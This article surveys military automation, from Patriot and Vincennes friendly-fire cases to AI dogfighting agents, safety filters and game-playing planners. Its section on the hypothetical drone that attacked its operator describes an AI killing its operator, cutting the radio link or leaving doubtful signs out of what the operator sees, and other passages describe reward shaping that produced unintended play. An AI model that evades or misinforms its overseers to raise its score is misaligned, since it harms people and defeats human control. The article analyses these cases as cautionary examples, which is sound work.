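Hawley traces the problem to the origins of the automatic mode. Engineers adapted it from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there was little other traffic to mistake for a target. When the Army introduced the Patriot in 1984, it advised crews not to use automatic mode. Crews then used the mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, and the Army came out of the war confident in it, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army then reduced crews' experience and training. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about the risks of relying on automation, but he could not persuade the people developing the system and its training.

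After the 2003 losses, the general in charge of the Army's air-defence centre asked how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. After hours with nothing to do, an operator has one minute to work out what is happening, decide whether the computer is wrong and intervene. He concluded that automation often increases the need for training.

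This evidence doesn't measure how much trust influenced either launch. The investigators worked backwards from two accidents, and Hawley had an interest in showing that his warning was right. Still, the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board both found that crews had been taught to trust the software. Hawley also reports that similar incidents kept happening in later tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script. Those incidents are better evidence than the accidents alone, because the same weakness appeared again after people knew to look for it.

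### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

More trust in the machine might have prevented an earlier disaster. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship, but it was climbing on its way to Dubai and transmitting a civilian code.

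The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. One of them associated the aircraft with a military IFF code, probably because his equipment was still picking up signals from the airfield the aircraft had left. The investigators blamed stress and the crew's unconscious tendency to fit information to the attack they expected.

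Telling operators to trust the computer less would have been good advice for the Patriot crew in Kuwait, which accepted a wrong label, but bad advice for the Vincennes crew, which misread data that was largely right. Design also played some part in the Vincennes crew's error, because the ship's large screens did not show altitude beside each track. Fogarty's report recommended considering whether to add it.

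### The case for automatic fire

Ballistic missiles are the main reason to let a Patriot fire automatically. Despite his criticism, Hawley says that engaging them is too complex and too quick for direct human control. Direct control is hardest when many missiles arrive together. Hypothetically, if six arrived within a minute and a careful check took 30 seconds, one operator could check only two of them. Hawley warns that crews can also trust automation too little and prevent it from acting when it needs to.

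The Patriot's record against missiles in 2003 supports this case. The Defense Science Board found that Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

After White's death, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says that getting permission often takes longer than the time available to intercept a ballistic missile, so the order effectively removed the Patriot from combat. No more missiles came, which he attributes to luck.

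This argument is much weaker for tracks that could be aircraft. A ballistic missile's speed and path usually distinguish it from a jet, but the criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to include a Tornado coming in to land. Even the ballistic-missile mode depends on accurate tracks to be safe, as the false track on 2 April shows.

### What changed afterwards

During the war, commanders barred Patriot crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. By then some pilots regarded the Patriots as a threat. An American F-16 had fired on a Patriot battery and destroyed its radar, and one F-16 pilot said the batteries "were locking us up on a regular basis".

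The British review recommended an IFF check for every aircraft after take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. By May 2004 the ministry was carrying out the review's recommendations. The Defense Science Board wanted Patriot operators to have more control, supported by new software, displays and training. The board was puzzled that the Mode 4 IFF system still had not been properly fixed, even though it had performed poorly in many exercises before the war.

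The Army increased oversight of decisions to fire and included incidents like those of 2003 in its training. It now teaches crews to question the system's classifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire, so the conflict between safety and speed remained.

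### Friendly fire since 2024

Two confirmed friendly-fire incidents have destroyed American aircraft since 2024, and there is no public evidence that automation caused either.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, a ship of the Vincennes's class, shot down an F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both of the downed jet's crew members survived. The cruiser's crew had mistaken the jet for a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group had left IFF faults largely unaddressed and that its data network suffered regular outages. These problems resemble those of 2003, but investigators blamed the captain's decision to engage, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent", as Task & Purpose reported. The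 Navy also cited a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser in findings published in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

The second incident came during the war with Iran. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three F-15Es on 2 March, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. That description suggests a ground battery, but unnamed sources told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 was believed to be responsible. If they are right, the shootdown was probably a pilot's mistake.

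A third loss may also have been friendly fire. An American F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026, and its pilot was rescued. Iran's military said another American F-16 had shot it down by mistake, according to Arab News' *Iran's military blames friendly fire for US F-16 crash*. Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire was the cause, according to Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026).

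## AI fighter pilots, from simulation to the F-16

Unlike the Patriot, the programs that have flown American test fighters since December 2022 learned to fight through reinforcement learning in huge numbers of simulated battles. Their developers call each program an *agent* because it observes a situation and acts on it without waiting for instructions. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, began this work in 2019 with a project called Air Combat Evolution.

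DARPA started with the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft. Pilots must master its manoeuvres before moving on to harder missions. A fight between two aircraft also has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is easy to score.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

The first step was a contest in simulated F-16s. Eight teams, ranging from Lockheed Martin to a four-person firm, had less than a year to build an agent. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and practice opponents, which the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, while a better one used a scripted manoeuvre chosen according to the state of the fight.

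The laboratory's best opponent learned by self-play. Its developers saved frozen copies of earlier versions and trained the newest version against them, using the stronger ones more often. Once the newest version won often enough, they added a copy of it to the collection. This variety of opponents helped stop the program from learning tricks that worked only against its latest version.

In the final in August 2020, an agent from Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed Martin's agent by 16 kills to 4. It then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, 5–0. Heron's agent won most of these fights with accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first met head-on. In the fifth fight, Banger survived the early passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. He was evidently still trying new tactics, and five fights are too few to show whether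 he would have found one that worked.

### How the runner-up learned to fight

Lockheed Martin's agent finished second in the AlphaDogfight Trials and also beat an Air Force pilot 5–0. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, explain how they trained it. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received measurements of both aircraft and set its own ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle.

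The simulator did not model bullets. An aircraft lost health whenever it was inside a narrow two-degree cone in front of its opponent's nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. If *d* is the distance in feet, then within that range:

damage per second = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

A shot did 0.2 damage per second from 2,500 feet away and 0.8 from 1,000 feet away. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it flew below an altitude of 1,000 feet.

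An untrained agent that moves at random will hardly ever point its nose so precisely. It could fly thousands of fights without scoring and have nothing to learn from. The team therefore used *reward shaping*, giving points for intermediate steps that usually lead to a win. The agent gained points for getting behind its opponent, closing the distance from there and lining up a shot. It lost points when the opponent lined up a shot or when it flew too low.

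The altitude penalty shows how much such a reward depends on its designers' choices. The real limit was 1,000 feet, but the team built in a margin by setting the penalty close to zero at 1,400 feet, 2 points at 1,300 and almost 4 at 1,200. The agent therefore learned to stay well above the limit.

The team trained three separate policies with different rewards:

- The *control zone* policy tried to get behind the opponent and stay there, in a position from which the opponent could not easily escape.
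- The *aggressive shooter* earned extra for close shots, which do the most damage but leave it more exposed to a counter-move.
- The *conservative shooter* earned the same for a shot at any distance within range, so it tried to keep a scoring position even when each shot did little damage.

The shooters' rewards did not depend on being behind the opponent, so both learned to attack from any side, including head-on. The team then froze all three policies and trained a fourth, the *policy selector*, to choose among them ten times a second. Training took up to a month for the low-level policies and up to a week for a selector. The agent first trained against easy scripted opponents, then harder ones, including earlier versions of itself. It faced 30 opponents in all, not counting itself.

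Reward shaping seems to have helped. One selector, which received points only for shooting and for avoiding being shot, won 91 more fights than it lost across 300 tests. Two selectors that used the same low-level policies, but also had rewards for pointing at the opponent and staying high, won 119 and 126 more than they lost. These two also trained from a different mix of starting positions, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

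DeMay and colleagues warn that shaping often encourages behaviour the designer did not intend, and this happened with Lockheed Martin's agent. To give the shooters more practice in each fight, the team had multiplied both aircraft's health by ten. An opponent with that much health can survive many hits, so it makes sense to break off an attack and prepare for the next one. In the final, Lockheed's agent kept breaking off inside 800 feet, while Heron's pressed on and destroyed it. Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots than Heron's, but from farther away, where they did less damage.

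Pope and colleagues suspect that the extra health caused this habit. They had also left the opponent's remaining health out of the agent's observations and rewards, so the agent had no way to learn when one more shot would win. They concluded that they had accidentally trained it to give away near victories.

### What the contest allowed

*AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (DARPA, 2020) quotes the agency's programme manager as saying that the AI had beaten a human "in this limited environment". The most important limit was that the agents had perfect information. The simulator gave them the opponent's position, speed, attitude and health without sensor error. In a real fight, a pilot or a radar has to estimate most of this, and can lose track of the opponent altogether.

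If an agent misjudges its opponent's position by 100 feet sideways at a distance of 2,000 feet, its aim is off by almost three degrees, which is more than the full width of the firing cone. Heron's main advantage was its accuracy, so it would probably have lost some of that advantage with ordinary sensors.

Head-on attacks were also a reasonable gamble for the agents because a collision would destroy only a simulated aircraft. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may not be feasible when survival is the priority. The pilot fought in a virtual-reality headset, where an icon pointed towards the opponent and a red flash warned him when he was under fire.

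A gun duel between two aircraft is a small part of modern air combat. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) notes that fights beyond visual range have gradually become the main type. Much in these fights depends on when to switch on the radar and when to fire a missile, decisions the contest did not test.

### The X-62A flights

DARPA had planned to fly the agents on small drones next but went straight to a full-size jet. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School in California uses for experiments, and its computers can imitate the handling of other aircraft. In December 2022, three companies and the Johns Hopkins laboratory each flew agents on it, with a safety pilot on board, against simulated opponents with simulated weapons, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). Lockheed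 Martin's *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023) reports that AI controlled the jet for more than 17 hours.

In September 2023 AI agents flew the X-62A in a dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. The agents began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks. According to the Air Force's account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. That figure is probably their closing speed, which would put them little more than a second apart.

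The safety pilots could disconnect the AI but never had to during the dogfights. The number of dogfights is not public, so it is hard to know how reassuring this is. Kohler counts 21 test flights in total, whereas Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* says 21 missions came before the dogfights. Even if pilots had a one in ten chance of having to disconnect the AI on each flight, there would be an 11% chance of completing 21 flights without doing so, assuming the flights were independent.

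The 21 flights tested different versions of the software. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code over the course of the flights, and sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day. This was a good way to find and fix faults quickly, but a clean flight by one version is only weak evidence that the next version will fly safely.

Officials withheld the results of the dogfights on national security grounds. DARPA's programme manager told reporters that asking who won does not capture the nuance of the testing, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. That is fair for a test of flight safety, but because the results were withheld, the public evidence for AI beating human fighter pilots still comes from simulators.

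The magazine reports that the agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation before the flights, but that the simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe. The agents incurred no penalty for turns that would have damaged a real F-16. The developers added structural limits before the live fights.

The programme also studied whether pilots trusted the AI. Researchers fitted two-seat L-29 training jets with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses, and looked for signs of trust or unease. High trust alone is a poor goal, as the Patriot crews of 2003 show, because pilots need to know when the AI is likely to be wrong.

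### The simulation-to-reality gap

DARPA reported "some differences" between the first flights and the simulations but did not describe them. The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the loss of performance when an agent trained in simulation is used in the real world. It arises because the agent learns to win in the simulator, even in ways that depend on the simulator's errors. If the simulated jet turns slightly faster than the real one, the agent may learn an attack that relies on the faster turn and then miss its shot in a real flight.

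Pope and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes won a fight on one type of graphics processor and lost the identical fight on another. The processors' outputs differed by only about one part in a million, probably because of rounding, but the agent acted 50 times a second and the differences accumulated. The team dealt with this by cutting off the later decimal places.

A larger mismatch can ruin an agent's performance, as *BVR Sim* (2026) shows with five simulated aircraft. The researchers trained one policy only in an F-16 and another in all five aircraft. In each aircraft, a separate controller turned the policy's commands into control movements. The researchers tested both policies with each aircraft's correct controller settings, then with F-16 settings in every aircraft. Each figure below is the percentage of 960 fights won against the same rule-based opponent.

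| Aircraft flown | F-16 training, correct settings | F-16 training, F-16 settings | Training in all five, correct settings | Training in all five, F-16 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | 53 | 53 | 66 | 66 |
| F-15 | 47 | 25 | 53 | 36 |
| F/A-18 | 22 | 2 | 34 | 1 |
| F-22 | 80 | 0 | 77 | 0 |
| F-4N | 32 | 26 | 47 | 45 |

The F-16 policy won 80% of its fights in the F-22 with the correct settings and none with the wrong ones, although its tactics were the same. Training in all five aircraft improved most of the results, but the F-22 and the F/A-18 still did poorly. The researchers had only the totals from an old experiment, and every fight took place in simulation. These numbers therefore do not measure the gap for a real jet, but they show that good tactics can be useless if the layer beneath them does not match the aircraft.

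Developers can make an agent less fragile by varying the simulator during training, for example by changing the drag or adding sensor errors. The agent then has to find tactics that work across a range of conditions. This helps only if the range includes conditions like those in real flight. An enemy could also try to train an adversarial policy, a way of fighting designed to beat this particular agent.

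### Limits outside the agent

Engineers can also place a separate safety program between the agent and the aircraft to check each command and change any that would break a limit. This method is attractive because the engineers don't have to understand why the agent chose a command.

One version uses a *control barrier function*, a number that is positive while the aircraft is safe and zero at the limit. For a minimum altitude, let *h* be the height above that minimum. The safety program can then enforce the rule:

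rate of descent ≤ k × h

In a simplified, invented example, the minimum altitude is 1,000 feet and k is 0.1 per second. The aircraft may descend at up to 200 feet per second at 3,000 feet and 50 feet per second at 1,500 feet, but may not descend at all at 1,000 feet. If the agent orders a dive of 120 feet per second at 1,500 feet, the safety program reduces it to 50. A real system also has to allow for the time the jet needs to pull out of a dive.

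*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested this kind of filter on a simulated X-62A. A network trained by reinforcement learning flew the jet towards another aircraft, and the filter had to make it turn away. The real X-62A flew with a related system, Guardrails, in September 2024. According to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Guardrails passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the limits. The pilot was human, however, and an agent trained in billions of simulated fights may push against a limit in ways no human would try.

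Test teams also restrict where and when an agent flies. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a safety study for such a flight test, assumed clear weather, set minimum and maximum altitudes and required every scenario to be simulated beforehand. These precautions are sensible, but few would be available in a war. A filter also depends on data about the other aircraft's position, so it can fail when the sensors do. It enforces only limits written as formulas, and a ban on attacking airliners is harder to write that way than a minimum distance of 500 feet, because the system must first recognise an airliner.

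### From one test jet to ordinary fighters

*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not yet combine AI flight with real sensors, uncooperative opponents or the contested conditions an enemy would create. Later flights have partly closed the sensor gap.

The Swedish aircraft maker Saab and Helsing tested long-range combat in a Gripen E fighter over the Baltic Sea. On three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Helsing's agent Centaur controlled some of the manoeuvres. On the third flight, Centaur used data from the Gripen E's sensors and faced a piloted Gripen D. The team varied the starting distances and speeds and switched off the data from command and control, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025).

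Accounts differ on Centaur's role in firing. Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* says it issued "fire commands", while The War Zone's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* says it gave the pilot cues to fire simulated weapons. If the second account is right, Centaur flew the aircraft but acted only as a decision-support system for the shot, and the pilot remained in the loop.

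In late 2025 an agent from Lockheed Martin flew the X-62A away from a simulated surface-to-air missile. Students at the Test Pilot School helped design the scenario and shape the training. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points after billions of simulated missions. It claims that the skill transferred robustly from simulation to flight, but gives no success rate. Defense One (2026) reported that the AI detected the missile, but the warning was simulated, so the flights tested the escape manoeuvre far more than detection.

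To narrow the gap between simulation and flight, the engineers reproduced the agent's behaviour from each flight in their simulator, corrected the agent and sent an update to the aircraft within hours. They also tested software that monitors whether the agent behaves in flight as it did in simulation. This software could warn a pilot that the agent has entered conditions it did not train for.

The next step was to let AI agents fly standard F-16s. The Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model (VENOM) programme fits these jets with a kit that lets an agent operate the flight controls and sensors. According to DARPA (2026), the kit leaves the jet's core software unchanged and lets the pilot change between human and AI control with a switch. The modified jets made their first check flights from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida in June 2026, and an agent flew one in July (DVIDS,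 *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, 2026).

These flights show that the method no longer depends on a unique aircraft, but they reveal less about combat. Noude (2026) reports in *États-Unis : un F-16 de combat piloté par l'intelligence artificielle réussit son vol* that nobody touched the controls for most of one flight, but the official announcements omit the exact time under AI control and the manoeuvres flown.

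Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (4 August 2026) describes a more demanding test on the X-62A, in which an agent used an infrared sensor to track a real T-38 jet and fly into position to attack it. The agent made 27 intercepts over eight flights. It did not have the perfect information that agents had in 2020, but nothing in the announcement suggests that the T-38 tried to escape or deceive the sensor.

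DARPA now plans to use the VENOM jets for multi-aircraft fights beyond visual range. The Air Force also wants more than a thousand drones, which it calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft, to fly beside crewed fighters. In 2024 the head of the Test Pilot School said there was no route to certify machine-learning flight control as safe. American approval rules for autonomous weapons, which are separate from safety certification, govern whether such an aircraft may choose its own targets.

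### How much a broken rule should cost

Developers have to decide how heavily to penalise unsafe behaviour during training. In an invented example, an agent's score is its chance of winning minus *c* times its chance of breaking a safety rule:

score = P(win) − c × P(breach)

A bold policy wins 90% of its fights and breaks a rule in 20%. A careful policy wins 70% and breaks a rule in 1%. The two have equal scores when:

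0.90 − 0.20c = 0.70 − 0.01c

This gives c = 0.20 / 0.19, or about 1.05. The agent learns to be bold when c is below that value and careful when c is above it.

A designer might reasonably set c to 1, so that one breach cancels one win. The bold policy then scores 0.70 and the careful one 0.69, so the agent learns the bold policy and breaks a rule in one in five fights. Leaving a rule out, as the early simulations did with the limits of the airframe, is the same as setting c to zero.

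The simulation-to-reality gap can cause an agent to learn the wrong policy even when the designer has chosen a sufficient penalty. Suppose that c is 2, but the simulator detects only half of the bold policy's breaches, giving a rate of 10% instead of the true 20%. The bold policy then scores 0.70 in training, above the careful policy's 0.68, so the agent learns the bold policy, although its true score in the air is 0.50.

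A hard limit avoids the problem of choosing c. For example, the developers could reject any policy that breaks a rule in more than 2% of fights, however often it wins. They would still have to measure the breaches correctly, and the aircraft might win fewer fights. In combat that could be serious, because an aircraft forbidden to descend below 1,000 feet cannot dive lower to escape a missile.

### The drone that attacked its operator

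In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the U.S. Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, gave a far more alarming example of a badly chosen reward, which drew wide attention. According to the Royal Aeronautical Society's summary of its London conference, which Willison (2023) quotes, he described a simulated drone whose job was to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for destroying sites, but a human operator gave the final permission for each attack. When the operator refused permission, the drone attacked the operator.

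The test never happened. In a correction reproduced in Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* (2023), Hamilton told the society that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any armed AI, real or simulated, in this way, but still called the result "a plausible outcome". The story is therefore not evidence that a military AI has attacked its operator, or of how likely one would be to do so.

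It does illustrate Wiener's warning about machines that pursue a goal literally. Suppose there are ten missile sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on three. A drone that obeys earns seven points. If its program lets it attack without permission once the operator is gone, it can earn ten by killing the operator first. Deducting points for killing the operator would not be enough, because the drone could make the same gain by cutting the radio link.

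But this outcome occurs only if the designers award points for forbidden targets, make the drone able to attack its operator or the link, and train it long enough to discover that such an attack raises its score. Lockheed Martin's dogfighting agent could not have learned this, because it controlled only the flight of one aircraft and its simulator contained no operator.

Designers can remove the incentive in the story by giving points only for attacks the operator has approved. A drone without an operator then earns nothing, while a drone that obeys the operator still earns its seven points. This remedy works less well if the program also prepares the information the operator relies on. The program could then earn more points by leaving out signs that a target is doubtful, and all ten attacks would appear in the log as properly approved.

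## Game-playing programs as military planners

An AI fighter pilot controls one aircraft for a few minutes, whereas a planner decides where many units should go, in what order, and what they should do when the enemy interferes. Officers call each candidate plan a *course of action*. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) divides military planning into four steps: analysing the mission, developing courses of action, testing them in a war game and choosing one. The staff must also predict what the enemy will do, and a plan built on a wrong prediction may fail.

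Game-playing programs look promising for military planning because they don't need a fixed prediction of what the enemy will do. They practise against an opponent that is also trying to win, and they can play far more games than any human planning staff.

### From Go and poker to planning

In Go, both players see the whole board. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016 by combining self-play with a search through possible replies. Commanders rarely have such complete information, so poker, where each player hides cards, is closer to their problem. In January 2017, a program called Libratus beat four professionals at two-player poker over 120,000 hands, as Fortune (2019) reported. Noam Brown and his supervisor, Tuomas Sandholm, built it at Carnegie Mellon University.

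The video game StarCraft II adds time pressure and large forces. Players move many units at once and see only the parts of the map near their own forces. DeepMind's AlphaStar first imitated recorded human games and then improved by self-play in a league of programs, some of which were trained only to find weaknesses in the others. Google DeepMind (2019) reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of active players.

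These successes do not settle whether the methods suit real command. The review *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence* (2021) called the question "a matter of debate and exploration".

### A convoy and an ambush

Libratus was designed for equilibrium play, in which neither side can gain by changing its policy if the other side keeps its own. When players hide information from each other, equilibrium play usually requires choosing actions at random with calculated probabilities.

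Suppose a convoy must take road A or road B, and the enemy has one ambush party. Road A runs through a gorge where an ambush destroys ten vehicles. Road B is open, and an ambush there destroys two. If the sides choose different roads, the convoy loses nothing.

| Vehicles lost | Ambush on A | Ambush on B |
|---|---|---|
| Convoy takes A | 10 | 0 |
| Convoy takes B | 0 | 2 |

If the convoy always takes B, the enemy will notice and wait there, and the convoy will lose two vehicles every time. Choosing by coin toss is worse, because an enemy waiting on A will destroy five on average.

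Let *p* be the probability that the convoy takes A. An ambush on A costs it 10p vehicles on average, and an ambush on B costs 2(1 − p). The convoy's worst case is as small as possible when these are equal:

10p = 2(1 − p), so p = 1/6

The convoy should take A one time in six. Its expected loss is then about 1.67 vehicles, wherever the enemy waits. The commander could publish these odds as long as the result of each die roll stays secret. By the same calculation, the enemy should wait on A one time in six.

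This policy protects the convoy against a clever enemy but doesn't take advantage of a foolish enemy's mistakes. If the enemy always waits on A, a convoy that always takes B loses nothing, while one following the equilibrium policy still loses 1.67 vehicles on average. Wiener saw the same drawback in planning for a perfect enemy.

The example also assumes that the planner knows the rules. In a war there may be a third road, or the enemy may have drones that can watch both roads. The enemy's aims may also be unknown. An enemy who wants to delay the convoy, or to film a burning truck, won't assign the two ambushes the values in the table. The guarantee also holds only for two sides whose interests are exactly opposed, so it doesn't apply to a war with allies and bystanders.

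Officers may also disagree about the scores. Suppose road B passes through a village, and the staff judge that an ambush there, counting the harm to villagers, is as bad as losing five vehicles. The convoy should then take A one time in three, for an expected loss of 3.33. If the planner keeps the old odds, an enemy who waits on B inflicts an average loss of 4.17. The calculation can't determine whether two or five is the right score.

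### Strategy Robot and Gamebreaker

Sandholm founded a company called Strategy Robot in early 2018 to adapt his laboratory's methods for government use, including war games and military planning. That August it received a two-year U.S. Army contract worth up to $10 million, according to a magazine report republished by CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. nextpit mentions at least one other military contract and says Sandholm was reluctant to give details. The contracts show that the Pentagon was interested, but not that the planning worked.

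DARPA was more open about Gamebreaker, a program on *game balance* that began in May 2020. A game is balanced if two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Commercial designers want balance because lopsided games are dull, but armed forces want an advantage. DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams, including Heron Systems, which won the AlphaDogfight Trials that summer. Each team had to find what unbalanced one game, then try the same method on a second game to show that the method was not specific to the first.

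Northrop Grumman chose *Command: Modern Operations*, a commercial simulator of naval and air combat. The simulator shows a submarine only where a sensor last detected it, and users can replace its public figures for missile speeds or sensor ranges with secret ones. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* (2020) put the contract at $1 million, which is tiny for the Pentagon.

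*Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning* (Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues, 2021) studied a small StarCraft II battle between soldiers called Marines and creatures called Roaches. The team varied the health and attack strength of both sides by up to 50% and had ready-made DeepMind agents play ten games with each of 601 combinations, for 6,010 games in all. From these games the team built a simplified mathematical model of how a battle develops, which made it possible to search for balanced settings without playing every game.

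The Marines' attack strength affected the result far more than the other three quantities. Experienced players already knew this, and many improve that attack early. Their agreement with the result supports the method, but the program did not discover a new strategy. The team used the same agents at every setting and assumed that they stayed evenly matched. An agent trained with normal Marines may play badly with weak ones, so some of the measured imbalance could come from the agents.

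The Purdue University team worked on a simpler game, microRTS. In DeLaurentis, Panchal and Raz's *Toward Automated Game Balance*, a program predicted each player's chance of winning, identified the settings that made a game unfair and adjusted them until it was fair again. Both teams showed how to restore balance. A military user could run the same search to find conditions that favor one side, but would need a simulator that modeled the war accurately.

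The simulation-to-reality gap may be harder to spot in a plan than in a jet, because nobody can test a plan on a range the way they can test a jet. Wood and colleagues add that programs which learn from millions of games may produce strategies that people can neither predict nor explain. An officer may be unable to tell whether a strange plan is brilliant or relies on a mistake in the simulator.

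DARPA lists Gamebreaker as complete, but its summary gives no results. The summary also says that the detailed multi-service simulations in which a future program might search for winning strategies did not yet exist.

### GhostPlay's drone swarms

Germany's GhostPlay project, which began in 2021, built a more detailed simulation of a smaller problem. The Defence Ministry paid for it out of a €500 million pandemic subsidy for defence research, according to Defense News' *German military's metaverse promises virtual foes with an AI punch* (2023). 21strategies, the company in charge, already supplied software to financial traders.

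Most military simulations use an enemy that follows a script, so the results partly reflect what the scriptwriter expected. In GhostPlay, both sides learn. When the attackers find a tactic that works, the defenders train against it until they can beat it, and then the attackers train again. The developers hope this produces policies that no opponent can exploit.

Wild Hornets, a study for the German army, used this method to plan drone attacks on short-range air defences. The team modelled a piece of Bavarian countryside, with its buildings, trees and weather, and used the Gepard anti-aircraft tank as the defending weapon. *Erfolg braucht Taktik*, by Borchert, Brandlhuber and Schaal, summarises more than 1.2 million simulated runs and reports that 12 to 16 drones that could divide up the work among themselves were more likely to succeed than 100 that could not.

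A 2026 article on the project, *Are You REDy?*, reports that a swarm flying low and slowly succeeded in four missions out of ten against an automated Gepard, and in eight out of ten when the drones also coordinated. Against a Gepard with a human operator, coordination reduced the number of drones needed from about seven to four. In another scenario, small drones that could not reach a radar on a tall mast learned to call in a heavier missile to destroy it first.

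These figures are the project's own and come from a simulation built on public information about the weapons. The low flying is a particular weakness because, as Borchert and colleagues acknowledged, the drones could not yet fly that low, according to public information. In May 2024 the team transferred parts of the tactic to a real drone swarm in a live demonstration, but their account gives no success rate. The comparison between coordinated and uncoordinated swarms is probably more reliable than either rate alone, because errors in the simulated terrain or guns would affect both. Janes reports that a naval version, GhostPlay@SEA, now simulates swarms of unmanned boats and aircraft.

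### A planner for ten soldiers

An infantry squad may have only a few hours to plan an attack, and it has no staff with a supercomputer. In *AGAMOTTO*, Corbett (2026) describes a prototype he is developing for such units at the U.S. Army Cyber Institute. The prototype recreates the leader's map in a simulator, including the known positions of both sides. It can then play through the leader's plan or use reinforcement learning to look for a better one.

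Corbett tested it on a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. A squad of about ten had to attack and destroy an enemy squad of the same size. The program had data only on its own position and that of its objective. He allowed six hours for an answer, on a computer costing $4,000 to $5,000 that ran the simulation at 50 times normal speed.

The program's rewards and penalties were:

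- +5 for destroying the enemy unit and −5 for losing its own
- +0.45 for each enemy killed and −0.50 for each of its own soldiers killed
- +0.002 for each decision that brought it closer to the enemy and −0.0008 for each that took it farther away
- −0.002 for each collision with an obstacle

A fight ended after 5,000 steps, without any further reward or penalty. Corbett trained the program in five ways, changing one thing at a time.

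| Training | Average reward | Enemy killed per fight | Own losses per fight | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.75 | 0 | 0 | 229 |
| No bonus for exploring | 8.20 | 0 | 0 | 155 |
| Slower learning rate | 1.77 | 0 | 1 | 209 |
| Shorter stretches of experience | 8.66 | 0 | 0 | 212 |
| No reward for individual casualties | 2.04 | 1 | 0.5 | 211 |

All five finished in time, and none produced a successful attack. The three with the highest rewards killed nobody. Only the last killed any of the enemy, and its average reward was among the lowest.

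Corbett thinks the program settled too early on a fairly good route and never found the best one. The rewards suggest a possible reason. Killing ten enemies and destroying their unit without loss earns 9.5 points, but fighting risks losing about 10. If the program makes one decision per step, moving closer at all 5,000 steps would earn 10 points without firing a shot. Even pacing back and forth for 5,000 steps would earn 3 points, because a step forward gains more than a step back loses. Walking and avoiding the battle is therefore a reasonable way to score points, though not to carry out the order that the leader received.

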